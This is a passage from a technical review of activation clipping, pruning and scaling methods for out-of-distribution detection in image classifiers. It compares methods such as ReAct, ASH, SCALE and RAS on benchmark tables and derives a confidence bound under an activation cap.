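They try three OOD distributions: a normal one with a different mean, a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, and one that puts most OOD values far from the ID mean. With a strong bottleneck, the mean of the new value levels off at high activations for all three, which resembles clipping. With a weak bottleneck, the mean can fall again, as in the optimal curve of Zhao and colleagues. Low activations go to zero for the two distributions that allow more outliers, but not for the normal one. These results suggest that ReAct suits normally distributed OOD activations and a strong bottleneck, while VRA and pruning suit heavier tails.

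This gives a reason why no single rule should work best in every case. But the theory has no independent way to fix α, so it shows that a cap is optimal for some settings without predicting which settings suit a given network. Mondal and colleagues do report that stronger bottlenecks work better on noisier OOD sets. The theory also assumes that ID activations are normally distributed, which is doubtful for a ReLU layer because its outputs can't be negative.

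Their practical rule has three straight segments and seven parameters, which they tune for AUROC on a validation set that contains OOD images. It ranked among the top three of 21 methods on every dataset and architecture they tested. Because a curve with seven tuned parameters can approximate most of the earlier rules, these results are stronger evidence for the rule than for the theory behind it.

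### Pruning the vector

ASH, the pruning method of Djurisic and colleagues, takes its threshold from the input itself. It finds the pth percentile of one image's activations and sets everything below it to zero. The three versions differ in how they treat the rest:

- ASH-P leaves the surviving activations unchanged.
- ASH-B gives all of them the same value, s/n, where s is the sum of all activations before pruning and n is the number of survivors. The total therefore stays the same.
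- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(s/s′), where s′ is the sum of the survivors.

Djurisic and colleagues start from the idea that large networks produce far more detailed representations than classification needs, so simplifying them should do little harm. Unlike ReAct, ASH needs no statistics from training data, but it does need a value for p. On ImageNet, the best value ranged from 65 for ASH-B to 90 for ASH-S.

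The next table combines their ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 with those of Xu and colleagues on the same four OOD sets. All values are FPR95.

| OOD set | Energy score alone | ReAct | VRA | ASH-P | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.7% | 20.4% | 15.7% | 44.6% | 11.5% |
| SUN | 59.3% | 24.2% | 26.9% | 52.9% | 28.0% |
| Places | 64.9% | 33.9% | 37.9% | 61.8% | 39.8% |
| Textures | 53.7% | 47.3% | 21.5% | 42.1% | 11.9% |
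| Average | 58.4% | 31.4% | 25.5% | 50.3% | 22.8% |

VRA and ASH-S have clearly better averages than ReAct, but both are worse than ReAct on the two scenery sets, SUN and Places. Their advantage comes mostly from Textures, the set on which clipping helped least. Since both methods remove low activations, this suggests that texture images differ from ImageNet's objects more in their weak activations than in their strongest ones. An average over four OOD sets can depend heavily on whether one of them consists of textures.

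ASH-P, which only prunes activations, lowers average FPR95 by 8 points. ASH-S also multiplies the remaining activations and lowers it by almost 36 points, so most of the benefit comes from the multiplication.

### Why scaling up can help

Raising activations can improve detection, even though clipping works by lowering them, because detection depends only on how inputs score relative to one another. Raising them helps if the scores of ID inputs increase more than those of OOD inputs.

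SCALE, published in 2024, drops the pruning and keeps the multiplication. It computes

r = Q/Q_p

where Q is the sum of all activations and Q_p is the sum of those above the input's own pth percentile. It then multiplies the whole vector by exp(r). If a few large activations make up most of the total, r is close to 1. If many units share the total, r is larger. SCALE therefore favours inputs with evenly spread activations, and it relies on the same observation as ReAct, that OOD inputs often concentrate their activation in a few units.

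If only the largest of the four activations in the example counts towards Q_p, r is 2.0/0.9 = 2.22 for the ID input and 4.6/4.0 = 1.15 for the OOD input. The multipliers are then 9.2 and 3.2.

| Rule | OOD activations afterwards | ID energy | OOD energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-P | (0, 0, 4.0, 0) | 1.95 | 8.02 |
| ASH-B | (0, 0, 4.6, 0) | 4.02 | 9.21 |
| ASH-S | (0, 0, 12.6, 0) | 16.61 | 25.27 |
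| SCALE | (0.6, 0.3, 12.6, 0.9) | 32.30 | 26.21 |

Only SCALE scores the ID input above the OOD input. Pruning removes the ID input's second strong activation, which supplied almost half of its evidence for class 1. SCALE's result depends on the percentile, however. If the two largest activations count towards Q_p, SCALE's multipliers are 3.2 and 2.9, too similar to overcome the OOD input's lead.

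Scaling also increases the largest logit's share of the energy score. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that, without the constants b, this share approaches 100% as r grows. On a ResNet-50, the paper measures an average share of 97.6% for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images before scaling, and at least 99.9% for both afterwards. SCALE's score is therefore practically the largest logit times exp(r).

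The theory behind SCALE assumes rectified Gaussian activations, as ReAct's does for ID data. Under this assumption, if the ratio of mean to standard deviation is larger for ID than for OOD activations, there is provably a percentile at which r is larger for ID data. Scaling helps and pruning hurts at such a percentile, and the effects are reversed if the inequality is reversed. Guglielmo and Masana found that the condition on the ratios fails on three of four standard benchmarks. On those three, pruning should separate ID from OOD data better than scaling does over a broad range of percentiles.

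Their own detection results don't follow this pattern. With tuned percentiles, SCALE has a higher AUROC than both ASH-P and the plain energy score on ImageNet, its 200-class subset and CIFAR-100, but a lower one than both on CIFAR-10. The condition holds on only one benchmark, so SCALE helped on at least two where the condition fails. Tuning may have found a percentile at which scaling still helps, but then the condition is of little use for deciding when to apply SCALE.

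### Successors to SCALE

The ratio r loses its meaning when activations can be negative, as in many newer networks that have no ReLU before the output layer. When the sum Q is zero, as it is for the activations (2, −3, 1), r = 0 and SCALE changes nothing, however large the individual values are. If the −3 were slightly lower, r would be negative and SCALE would shrink the vector.

A 2025 successor sets negative activations to zero before computing r, and applies the factor to the logits instead of the activations. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling* computes r from absolute values. In the example, the largest absolute value counts towards Q_p, so r = 6/3 = 2. The method also subtracts a penalty from r, based on how much an input's activations lower the logit of the predicted class. If the contributions to the largest logit are 5, 2 and −3, the negative one makes up 3/10 of their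 total absolute value, and the penalty is this fraction times a constant. The fraction tends to be higher for OOD images on all the networks the paper examines.

The usual explanation for why taking absolute values helps, that it better separates the ratios of ID and OOD images, is incomplete. On DeiT3-B, a vision transformer, the correction made these ratios harder to tell apart but still improved detection over the original SCALE.

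*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the OOD score by a factor computed from values just before the penultimate layer. In a ResNet, each penultimate activation is the average of a small grid of values, one for each region of the image, and averaging discards the grid's maximum and standard deviation. Catalyst computes the maximum, standard deviation or mean of each unit's grid, caps each result at a threshold and adds the results to get the factor.

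If the statistic is the mean, the factor is the sum of the clipped penultimate activations. In the example, the factor is 2.0 for the ID input and 1.6 for the OOD input, so the clipped energy scores of 3.54 and 2.70 become 7.08 and 4.32. Applying this factor alone to the unclipped energy score of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet lowered average FPR95 from 57.5% to 28.4%, slightly below the 30.8% that Hassan and colleagues measured for ReAct. Combining the factor with ReAct lowered average FPR95 to 17.0%, compared with 21.9% for SCALE.

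The clipped total is evidently a strong signal on this network. Hassan and colleagues report a 22.25% improvement over SCALE, a relative figure that amounts to 4.9 points. They found only marginal gains on the near-OOD task of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Multiplying the energy score also assumes that it is positive, since a larger factor makes a negative score lower.

### Directions that the output layer ignores

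A ResNet-50 turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 logits, so the activations can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. Clipping can still give different results for two vectors that differ only in such a direction. In the example network, (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and (1.7, 0, 0.1, 0.2) both produce the logits (3.5, 0.4) and therefore an energy score of 3.54. A cap of 1 leaves the first vector unchanged but lowers the second one's score to 2.27 by reducing its first activation to 1.

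In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) regard this as a fault. Their method, ActSub, uses singular value decomposition of W to find perpendicular directions in activation space and rank them by how much W amplifies each. It then splits every activation vector into a *decisive* part, which largely determines the logits, and an *insignificant* part, which hardly affects them. They place the boundary so that both parts have about the same average length on training images.

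ActSub then reshapes the decisive part with an existing method and computes its energy score. For the insignificant part, it measures how closely the direction matches the directions of the most similar images in a random tenth of the training set. It raises this similarity score to a power tuned on validation data and multiplies it by the energy score to get the final score.

Zöngür and colleagues find that the insignificant part is particularly useful for far-OOD data, while reshaping only the decisive part helps with near-OOD data. They suggest that training pushes all inputs, even unfamiliar ones, towards the known classes in the decisive directions but leaves the insignificant directions largely unchanged. This complicates their objection to ordinary clipping, because if the insignificant directions help show whether an input is unfamiliar, a cap that responds to them may sometimes improve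 detection by accident.

They also report that, in many networks, among the directions that change the logits at all through W, the one that changes them least is almost exactly the one that raises them all equally. One would expect this if each unit's weights average close to zero across the classes. It strengthens the doubt about ReAct's theory, which assumes that every class's weights have a positive sum.

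### Replacing the values by rank

RAS, the method of Guglielmo and Masana, replaces each activation with the average ID value at its rank, so it discards the activations' original sizes. It computes these averages once from training images.

If the profile in the example is (1.0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the OOD input's activations become (0.2, 0.1, 1.0, 0.7). The peak of 4.0 falls to 1.0, but the next activation rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The energy scores are 3.54 for the ID input and 2.99 for the OOD input.

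After this replacement, every input has the same set of values and therefore the same total. Inputs differ only in which units get which values, so the score depends entirely on which units respond most strongly. RAS has no threshold to tune, works with negative activations, and, unlike a cap, raises the peaks of inputs whose activations are unusually flat.

### Counting the excess as evidence

Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that capping may throw away useful information. With a cap of 1, activations of 4 and 40 lead to the same score, although 40 is much stronger evidence that something is wrong. Their method, CEA (capturing extreme activations), leaves the activations unchanged and adds a penalty to a novelty score, which is higher for less familiar inputs:

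new score = old score + λ‖max(h(x) − τ, 0)‖₂

The penalty is the length of the vector of excesses above a threshold τ. With τ = 1, it is zero for the example's ID input and 3 for the OOD input. With the negated energy score as the novelty score, any λ above 1.6 makes the OOD input more novel than the ID input.

CEA's threshold τ is much higher than ReAct's. Azizmalayeri and colleagues take the 99.9th percentile of ID activations for tabular data, or the 99.999th for images, and multiply it by 1.1. They set λ to the average novelty score divided by the average penalty, ignoring signs, with both averages taken over ID validation data. Because hardly any ID activation exceeds τ, the average penalty is tiny and λ is large. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.001, then λ is 500, and a penalty of only 0.01 adds 5 to the score. In practice, CEA probably behaves much like a rule that flags an input when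 any activation is clearly outside the ID range.

The main tests multiply one variable in the tabular records and average the results over up to 50 choices of variable per dataset and three random seeds. Adding CEA to softmax confidence improved the average AUROC by 45.6%. Softmax confidence is the score that the theory predicts will fail on such inputs, so it had a lot of room to improve.

A more realistic test used two sets of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-IV. Each set served as OOD data for a network trained on the other, and the networks used only the variables that both sets contain. CEA improved detection with softmax confidence by an average of 41.1%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested a tabular ResNet, a transformer and several image classifiers, and report that CEA didn't make detection worse in any scenario.

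These tests don't settle whether, for photographs, keeping the excess is better than removing it. Multiplying an input variable by 1,000 can push activations far beyond anything in the training data, whereas an ordinary photograph of an unknown plant may raise some of them only moderately, above ReAct's cap at the 90th percentile but below CEA's threshold. A detector can also combine the methods by computing the energy score from clipped activations and adding the penalty from the original ones.

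### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these rules favour inputs whose evidence comes from many moderately active units over those that depend on a few very active ones. ReAct, BATS and VRA limit very high activations, RAS replaces them, SCALE gives a smaller boost to inputs that have them, and CEA treats them as evidence of novelty. The explanations given for these rules otherwise conflict.

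The methods differ in how they treat weak activations. VRA and ASH treat them as noise, the fitted rule of Zhao and colleagues uses them with the opposite sign, and according to SCALE's theory, removing them does harm. On the ImageNet benchmark of Guglielmo and Masana, FPR95 for a ResNet-50 is 50.5% with the energy score, 46.0% with ASH-P, 35.1% with ASH-S and 34.0% with SCALE. Once the activations are scaled, removing the weak ones (ASH-S) or keeping them (SCALE) changes FPR95 by only about one point, so the treatment of weak activations doesn't explain much of the improvement on this network.

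The methods also treat the overall level of activation in conflicting ways. Catalyst multiplies the score by the clipped total, while RAS makes the total the same for every input, and both improve on the plain energy score. On the same ImageNet benchmark, RAS has an FPR95 of 40.9%, much worse than SCALE, which suggests that the activation sizes RAS discards were useful there. On CIFAR-10, RAS does better, with 40.2% against 71.8% for SCALE. Activation sizes that help to detect OOD inputs in one network can apparently make detection worse in another.

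Zhao and colleagues conclude that ID data are nearly enough to determine the best rule, while Mondal and colleagues conclude that the best rule depends on the OOD data. Zhao and colleagues' measurements support their own conclusion on seven of their eight OOD sets. On the eighth, ImageNet-O, the ID-only rule loses 11 points of AUROC, which supports Mondal and colleagues' conclusion.

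## Where clipping helps and where it fails

Guglielmo and Masana compared clipped and unclipped energy scores on nine trained classifiers, using the OpenOOD test sets. The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over the OOD sets. A dash means they report no softmax confidence result for that classifier.

| Data and network | Softmax confidence | Energy | Clipped energy | Change from clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
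| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.83 | 90.00 | 89.31 | −0.69 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.60 | 80.15 | 80.52 | +0.37 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.41 | 87.51 | 88.13 | +0.62 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 81.55 | 84.03 | 87.15 | +3.12 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | – | 76.76 | 84.27 | +7.51 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | – | 69.36 | 77.87 | +8.51 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | – | 59.36 | 80.85 | +21.49 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 81.03 | 72.35 | 79.12 | +6.77 |
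| ImageNet, Swin-T | 82.48 | 78.08 | 83.19 | +5.11 |

ImageNet-200 is the 200-class subset of ImageNet. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

Clipping makes little difference on the three ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10 it raises FPR95 from 48.24% to 51.12%, but the clipped figure has a standard deviation of 10.6 points over three training runs, so the increase could be due to chance. The small gains on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 are also within the variation between runs. On full ImageNet, clipping helps all six networks, by 3 to 21 points. Each of these results comes from a single trained network, but the gains are much larger than the differences between runs on the smaller datasets.

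Averaged over the near- and far-OOD sets, the ResNet figures agree to two decimals with those Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, probably because both papers draw on OpenOOD's public leaderboard. The two papers therefore count as one set of measurements for these networks.

The FPR95 figures in this section follow OpenOOD's convention of treating OOD inputs as the positive class, so they aren't comparable with those in the ReAct paper.

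### Clipped energy against softmax confidence

Clipped energy beats softmax confidence on four of the six classifiers with results for both methods, but the margin is large only on the ResNet-50, at 5.6 points. Softmax confidence is better by both AUROC and FPR95 on CIFAR-10 and ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-10, its advantage is slight by AUROC but large by FPR95 (37.2% against 51.1%).

Clipped energy can be worse than softmax confidence even where the table shows a large gain from clipping. On the ViT, clipping adds 6.8 points, but the unclipped energy score starts 8.7 points below softmax confidence, so someone who already uses softmax confidence would lose 1.9 points by switching to clipped energy. Clipping helps most on ConvNeXt-B, but the unclipped energy score there is not far above chance, so even a large gain may only improve a score that was a poor choice for that network.

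The energy score can go wrong when many logits rise slightly. With a thousand classes, if one class has a logit of 8 and the others have 0, the softmax confidence is 0.75 and the energy score is 8.29. If every class has a logit of 1.5, the network has no preference and its confidence is 0.001, but the energy score is 8.41, which rates this input as more familiar than the first. On both transformers, softmax confidence has the highest AUROC, followed by the largest logit and then the energy score. One would expect this order if OOD inputs often raise many logits slightly, but three averages are weak evidence for that explanation.

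Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined clipping with a stronger score called GEN, which measures how evenly softmax spreads its probability over the most likely classes. The next table compares their results with those for GEN alone. The unclipped ImageNet figures come from Guglielmo and Masana. They average 85.37% over the three networks, the same average that Pasarkar and Dieng report, so the comparison across papers seems safe.

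| Data and network | GEN | GEN with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.30 | 88.59 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.23 | 80.47 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.60 | 87.07 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 85.33 | 85.19 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 86.17 | 85.73 |

With GEN, clipping gives a clear improvement only on the ResNet-50. On the two transformers, GEN without clipping does better than energy with clipping, and clipping slightly lowers GEN's AUROC. Choosing a better score therefore seems to provide most of the gain that clipping gives the energy score on transformers.

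Newer methods that compare the penultimate vector with stored statistics of the training data perform even better. Pasarkar and Dieng propose a score that measures how much a new vector would add to the diversity of the training vectors in the likely classes. Its average AUROC over the ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T is 88.5%, compared with 83.2% for clipped energy in the first table. Clipping is still attractive because it is simple, and it added about 1% to the time per batch in a timing test by Guglielmo and Masana.

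### Near-OOD and far-OOD data

The two groups differ consistently, but averages over all OOD sets don't show it. This table splits the AUROC figures by group for the six classifiers that have all three scores.

| Data and network | Near: softmax | Near: energy | Near: clipped | Far: softmax | Far: energy | Far: clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
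| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 93.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 73.5 | 62.4 | 69.3 | 86.0 | 79.0 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 76.8 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 86.3 | 81.3 | 88.2 |

Clipped energy beats softmax confidence on four of the six classifiers on far-OOD data, but loses on four of the six on near-OOD data. With the ResNet-50, clipping raises the energy score's AUROC by 4.2 points on far-OOD data but by only 1.5 on near-OOD data. On ImageNet-200, clipping improves far-OOD detection but makes near-OOD detection slightly worse, so the overall average rises slightly.

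SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, is the hardest case for the ResNet-50. Clipping raises AUROC there from 72.1% to 73.0%, but FPR95 gets worse, rising from 76.5% to 77.6%, compared with 74.5% for softmax confidence. On iNaturalist, a far-OOD set of plant photographs, clipping cuts FPR95 from 31.3% to 16.7%. A detector that works well on unfamiliar plants may therefore perform poorly on classes that resemble the known ones.

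Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-50s trained in seven ways, six of which used some form of data augmentation. Clipping beat softmax confidence by 5.9 to 8.4 points on far-OOD data and by 0.6 to 2.5 points on near-OOD data.

One reason may be that far-OOD images differ from the training images in simple visual properties as well as in class. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, tested a detector that records the range of each activation on groups of training images and counts how many of a new input's activations fall outside those ranges. When they added three earlier layers to the penultimate one, far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 83.5% to 90.0%, while near-OOD AUROC fell from 79.6% to 77.1%. They attribute this to near-OOD images having edges, colours and textures similar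 to those of the training images. Similar images should also produce activations of similar size, so a cap would have little excess to remove.

OpenOOD sorted its ImageNet OOD datasets into near and far by detector performance, which makes this explanation partly circular for ImageNet. But the sorting didn't use the gain from clipping, so the smaller near-OOD gain on the ResNet-50 is still evidence about the method. ConvNeXt-B is an exception to the small near-OOD gains. Clipping raises its AUROC by 12 points on near-OOD data and 28 points on far-OOD data, both from very poor starting points.

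### Networks with negative activations

Penultimate activations can be negative in eight of the ten highly accurate ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list. Clipping handles negative activations much better than the pruning and scaling methods do, as measured by AUROC on ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 84.03 | 76.76 | 69.36 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
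| Clipping | 87.15 | 84.27 | 77.87 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| ASH-P | 85.44 | 63.24 | 31.68 | 16.89 | 22.32 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 32.59 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 60.10 | 65.22 | 68.64 |
| RAS | 86.55 | 83.78 | 83.31 | 84.86 | 81.48 |

SCALE is the best of these methods on the ResNet-50, the only network in the table with a ReLU before the output layer. On the other four networks it does worse than clipping, and on three of those it also does worse than the energy score alone. ASH-P and ASH-S fall far below 50% on ConvNeXt and ViT, so they usually rank OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs.

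SCALE and ASH-S use the factor exp(r), where r = Q/Q_p is the ratio of the sum of all activations to the sum of those above a percentile. If no activation is negative, Q_p cannot exceed Q, so r is at least 1. Raising the percentile removes terms from Q_p, so r cannot decrease.

Both rules fail when some activations are negative. For the activations (3, 1, 1, 2), keeping the largest four, three, two or one in Q_p gives a ratio r of 1, 1.17, 1.4 and 2.33. For (3, 1, −1, −2), the same steps give 1, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.33. The ratio falls as Q_p loses its negative terms, then rises when Q_p loses a positive one. It therefore no longer measures how evenly an input's activation is spread over the units, which is what made it useful.

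ASH-P has the lowest AUROC of all on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 even though it only prunes and never computes the ratio, so the faulty ratio can't be the whole explanation. After a ReLU, the lowest activations are close to zero, so removing them changes the logits little. Without a ReLU, the lowest activations may be large negative numbers that affect the logits as much as large positive ones do. Removing these activations probably does more damage than the faulty ratio. SCALE, which keeps them, loses only 3.7 points on ViT-B/16 compared with the plain energy score.

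The size of the failure on ConvNeXt-T is uncertain. Guglielmo and Masana report an AUROC of 70.9% for ASH in their supplement, but between 31% and 33% for the three versions of ASH in their main comparison. For ConvNeXt-B, the supplement's figure of 26.3% is close to the main figure for ASH-S.

Scaling can work on such networks if the percentile varies from input to input. AdaSCALE, a variant of SCALE, sets the percentile according to how far an image's activations move when the image changes slightly. It reaches up to 86.0% on ConvNeXt-B and 82.4% on ViT-B/16, but it needs an extra backward pass for every image.

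A cap works the same way whatever the signs of the activations, but it corrects only the upper end, not large negative values. On ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, the average OOD activations differ strongly from the ID ones at both ends. RAS adjusts both ends and beats clipping on these networks by 4.0 and 2.4 points. On ResNet-50, where ReLU prevents negative activations, clipping is slightly better than RAS.

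### Do OOD inputs produce larger activations?

The usual argument for clipping assumes that activations have stronger peaks on OOD data than on in-distribution data. In the sorted activation profiles of Guglielmo and Masana, this holds for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but the ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 have weaker peaks on OOD data on average. Consistent with this, clipping has a substantial effect only on the ResNet-50.

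Guglielmo and Masana suggest that the profile depends more on the model than on the dataset. ImageNet-200 is their best evidence, since it has the same OOD sets as ImageNet and takes its training images from ImageNet. But the two classifiers also differ in the number of classes and how they were trained. Profiles from a ResNet-18 trained on all thousand classes would help separate these explanations.

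These profiles, which sort the activations within each input, can lead to a different conclusion than the plots in the ReAct paper, which show each unit's mean across inputs. Suppose the ID inputs have activations (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and every OOD input has (2, 0, 0). The unit means are (1, 1, 1) on ID data and (2, 0, 0) on OOD data, so the first unit looks overactive on OOD data. But each OOD input has a lower peak than each ID input, and a cap of 2 would change only the ID inputs. A cap acts on each input separately, so the sorted profile is the better test of whether there is an excess for it to remove.

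Unusual activations can still help detect out-of-distribution inputs where clipping fails. Yahiaoui and colleagues' range-based detector, applied only to the penultimate layer of ResNet-18s from OpenOOD, reaches 90.0% on near-OOD and 92.5% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, about 2 to 3 points more than clipped energy. It scales each activation vector to the same length and uses separate ranges for groups of images within each class, so it can detect an unusual pattern even when no activation is unusually large overall.

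### Lowering high values and raising low ones

Guglielmo and Masana split RAS into two halves to find out which changes to the activations help. One half lowers activations above the ID average for their rank, as in the test already described, and the other raises activations below that average. The table shows the change in the energy score's AUROC, in points.

| Training data | Lowering only | Raising only | Both |
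|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 |

Lowering high activations and raising low ones each improve all four averages, and Guglielmo and Masana conclude that the benefit isn't limited to one direction. But lowering is more dependable, improving AUROC for all 22 combinations of training data and OOD set, while raising improves it for 17. On CIFAR-10, raising low activations worsens detection of the two digit sets, MNIST and SVHN, which nearly cancels the benefit of lowering high ones.

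On CIFAR-10, a single fixed cap lowers AUROC by 0.7 points, but a separate limit for each rank raises it by 1.5. Lowering strong activations is therefore not harmful in itself on this network. The drop more likely comes from using one cap for every rank, or from how that cap was chosen.

Raising low activations works much like lowering high ones. In three of the four cases, it brings the mean ID and OOD energy scores closer together, but it also narrows the spread of scores within each group.

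Using both halves together on ImageNet-200 shrinks the gap between the mean ID and OOD energy scores from 5.5 to 3.6. The standard deviation also falls, from 4.57 to 1.98 for ID data and from an average of 2.23 to 1.58 for OOD data. Measured in pooled standard deviations, the gap grows from about 1.5 to 2.0, so the scores overlap less.

Applying RAS to the activations slightly worsens softmax confidence as an OOD score, lowering its AUROC by 0.7 to 1.0 points on all four datasets. A plausible reason is that much of the spread in energy scores comes from differences in the overall level of the logits, which softmax already ignores. Clipping may not have the same effect, since the ReAct paper reports that it improved softmax confidence as an OOD score on that paper's test sets.

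### Tuning the cap

How researchers tune the cap affects how good clipping looks, because a badly chosen cap can be worse than none.

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for choosing hyperparameters on its test images. OpenOOD instead has separate validation images, which come from 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR classifiers and from OpenImage-O (1,763 images) for the ImageNet classifiers. The validation classes don't overlap with the test classes, but Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O each also supply a test set, so the validation images resemble part of the test data more closely than a user could count on in practice.

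Pasarkar and Dieng tuned their detectors on random noise images, as Sun and colleagues had done for ReAct. SCALE performed almost the same as when Guglielmo and Masana tuned it on real OOD images. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 85.1%, compared with their 85.2%, and the two papers' averages over three ImageNet networks agree to within 0.1 points. It is less clear that noise works as well for clipping. GEN lost 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 with a cap tuned on noise. Pasarkar and Dieng warn that noise may not represent the inputs a system receives after deployment.

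In principle, a well-tuned cap should never do harm, because a high enough cap leaves every activation unchanged. Since clipping hurt results on CIFAR-10, either the search didn't include such a cap or the cap that worked best on the validation images was too low for the test images. A user can guard against the first problem by including "no clipping" among the options. The second remains whenever the validation data differ from the data the model receives later.

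### Which images count as OOD

The measured benefit of clipping also depends on the choice of OOD sets. On the four sets in the ReAct paper, clipping raised the energy score's AUROC for an ImageNet ResNet-50 by 6.8 points. On OpenOOD's five sets, the gain is 3.1 points. The two tests used different network weights, but part of the difference comes from the near-OOD sets, which the original tests didn't include. On OpenOOD's far-OOD sets alone, the gain is 4.2 points.

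In the ReAct paper, clipping clearly improved the energy score of the CIFAR networks on LSUN-Resize, but this dataset may be a poor test. Zhang and colleagues exclude it because its images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. They also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenery set Places365 because these overlap with CIFAR classes. If such images stay in a test set, a detector scores lower for correctly recognising a familiar object.

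Results depend just as much on which data count as familiar. In what Zhang and colleagues call *full-spectrum* detection, the ID test data also include corrupted photographs, newly collected photographs, and drawings and other renditions of the known classes. The detector should accept all of these. Guglielmo and Masana report that AUROC for the ImageNet ResNet-50 then falls to 66.7% with the energy score, 73.6% with clipped energy and 67.7% with softmax confidence. Clipping improves the energy score by 7 points, more than in the standard test, but the clipped detector still confuses unfamiliar style with unfamiliar content. On ImageNet-200, clipped energy reaches only 60.9%, slightly below softmax confidence at 61.4%.

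### Judging detectors by all wrong answers

Another proposal is to judge a detector by whether it rejects all of the network's wrong answers. These would include every answer on an OOD input, because none of the listed classes is correct for it, and every misclassification of a familiar input. AUROC and FPR95 for OOD detection instead penalise a detector for rejecting a familiar input even if the network misclassifies it.

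The difference can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a network gets three inputs: a familiar one it classifies correctly, a familiar one it misclassifies, and an OOD one. Detector A scores them 9, 4 and 5, and detector B scores them 8, 9 and 5. B is perfect at OOD detection, while A is at chance because it scores the misclassified input below the OOD one. If the detectors are instead judged on whether they score the correctly classified input above the other two, A is perfect and B is at chance.

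Misclassified familiar inputs are too common to ignore. At 76.2% accuracy, the ResNet-50 misclassifies about 10,700 of the 45,000 familiar images in OpenOOD's ImageNet test, which is more than the 5,879 images in all of NINCO, the second near-OOD set. Zhang and colleagues say that an ideal classifier should both recognise unknown classes and classify the known ones accurately, but their detection metrics measure only the first ability.

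This criterion could favour softmax confidence over clipped energy. If two known classes each have a logit of 10 and a third has 0, softmax gives each leading class a probability of about 0.5, which correctly indicates that the answer may be wrong. The energy score is 10.7, higher than if only one class had a logit of 10. Clipping reduces this score only if it lowers the activations behind the two large logits, and it isn't designed to lower them more for ambiguous pictures than for clear ones.

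## What a cap on activations can guarantee

Azizmalayeri and colleagues proved that the confidence of a network with a linear output layer can tend to 1 only if some penultimate activation grows without limit. Clipping keeps every penultimate ReLU activation between 0 and the cap c, so the confidence computed from clipped activations cannot tend to 1. This holds for every input, whereas benchmark results for clipping vary with the network and the test images.

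Azizmalayeri and colleagues state the theorem for a single growing input variable, but the proof uses only the last layer, so it applies however the input changes. It therefore also covers multiplying the whole input by a growing factor α, the case in which Hein and colleagues proved that an unclipped ReLU network's confidence almost always approaches 1.

One of the guarantee's two conditions is that activations also have a lower limit, which a ReLU before the output layer provides. The proof shows that an activation goes to plus or minus infinity, and an upper cap rules out only plus infinity. For example, suppose a network has a single penultimate unit h = −x, with weights of −2 for class 1 and 0 for class 2. For positive x the logits are (2x, 0), so the confidence tends to 1 as x grows, although h never comes near an upper cap.

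The guarantee also requires the system to report probabilities computed from the clipped activations. If it uses clipping only for the OOD score and takes the class and confidence from the original activations, as Sun and colleagues suggest to preserve accuracy, the reported confidence can still approach 1.

### How much confidence the cap still allows

Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't say how high confidence can still rise under a cap. The bound below and the examples that apply it are original to this report.

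The lead of class k over class j is the sum of (Wₖᵢ − Wⱼᵢ)hᵢ over all units, plus bₖ − bⱼ. With every hᵢ between 0 and c, a term with a positive weight difference is largest at hᵢ = c, and a term with a negative one is largest at hᵢ = 0. Therefore

fₖ − fⱼ ≤ Mₖⱼ, with Mₖⱼ = c Σᵢ max(0, Wₖᵢ − Wⱼᵢ) + bₖ − bⱼ

and the confidence in class k is at most

1/(1 + Σⱼ exp(−Mₖⱼ))

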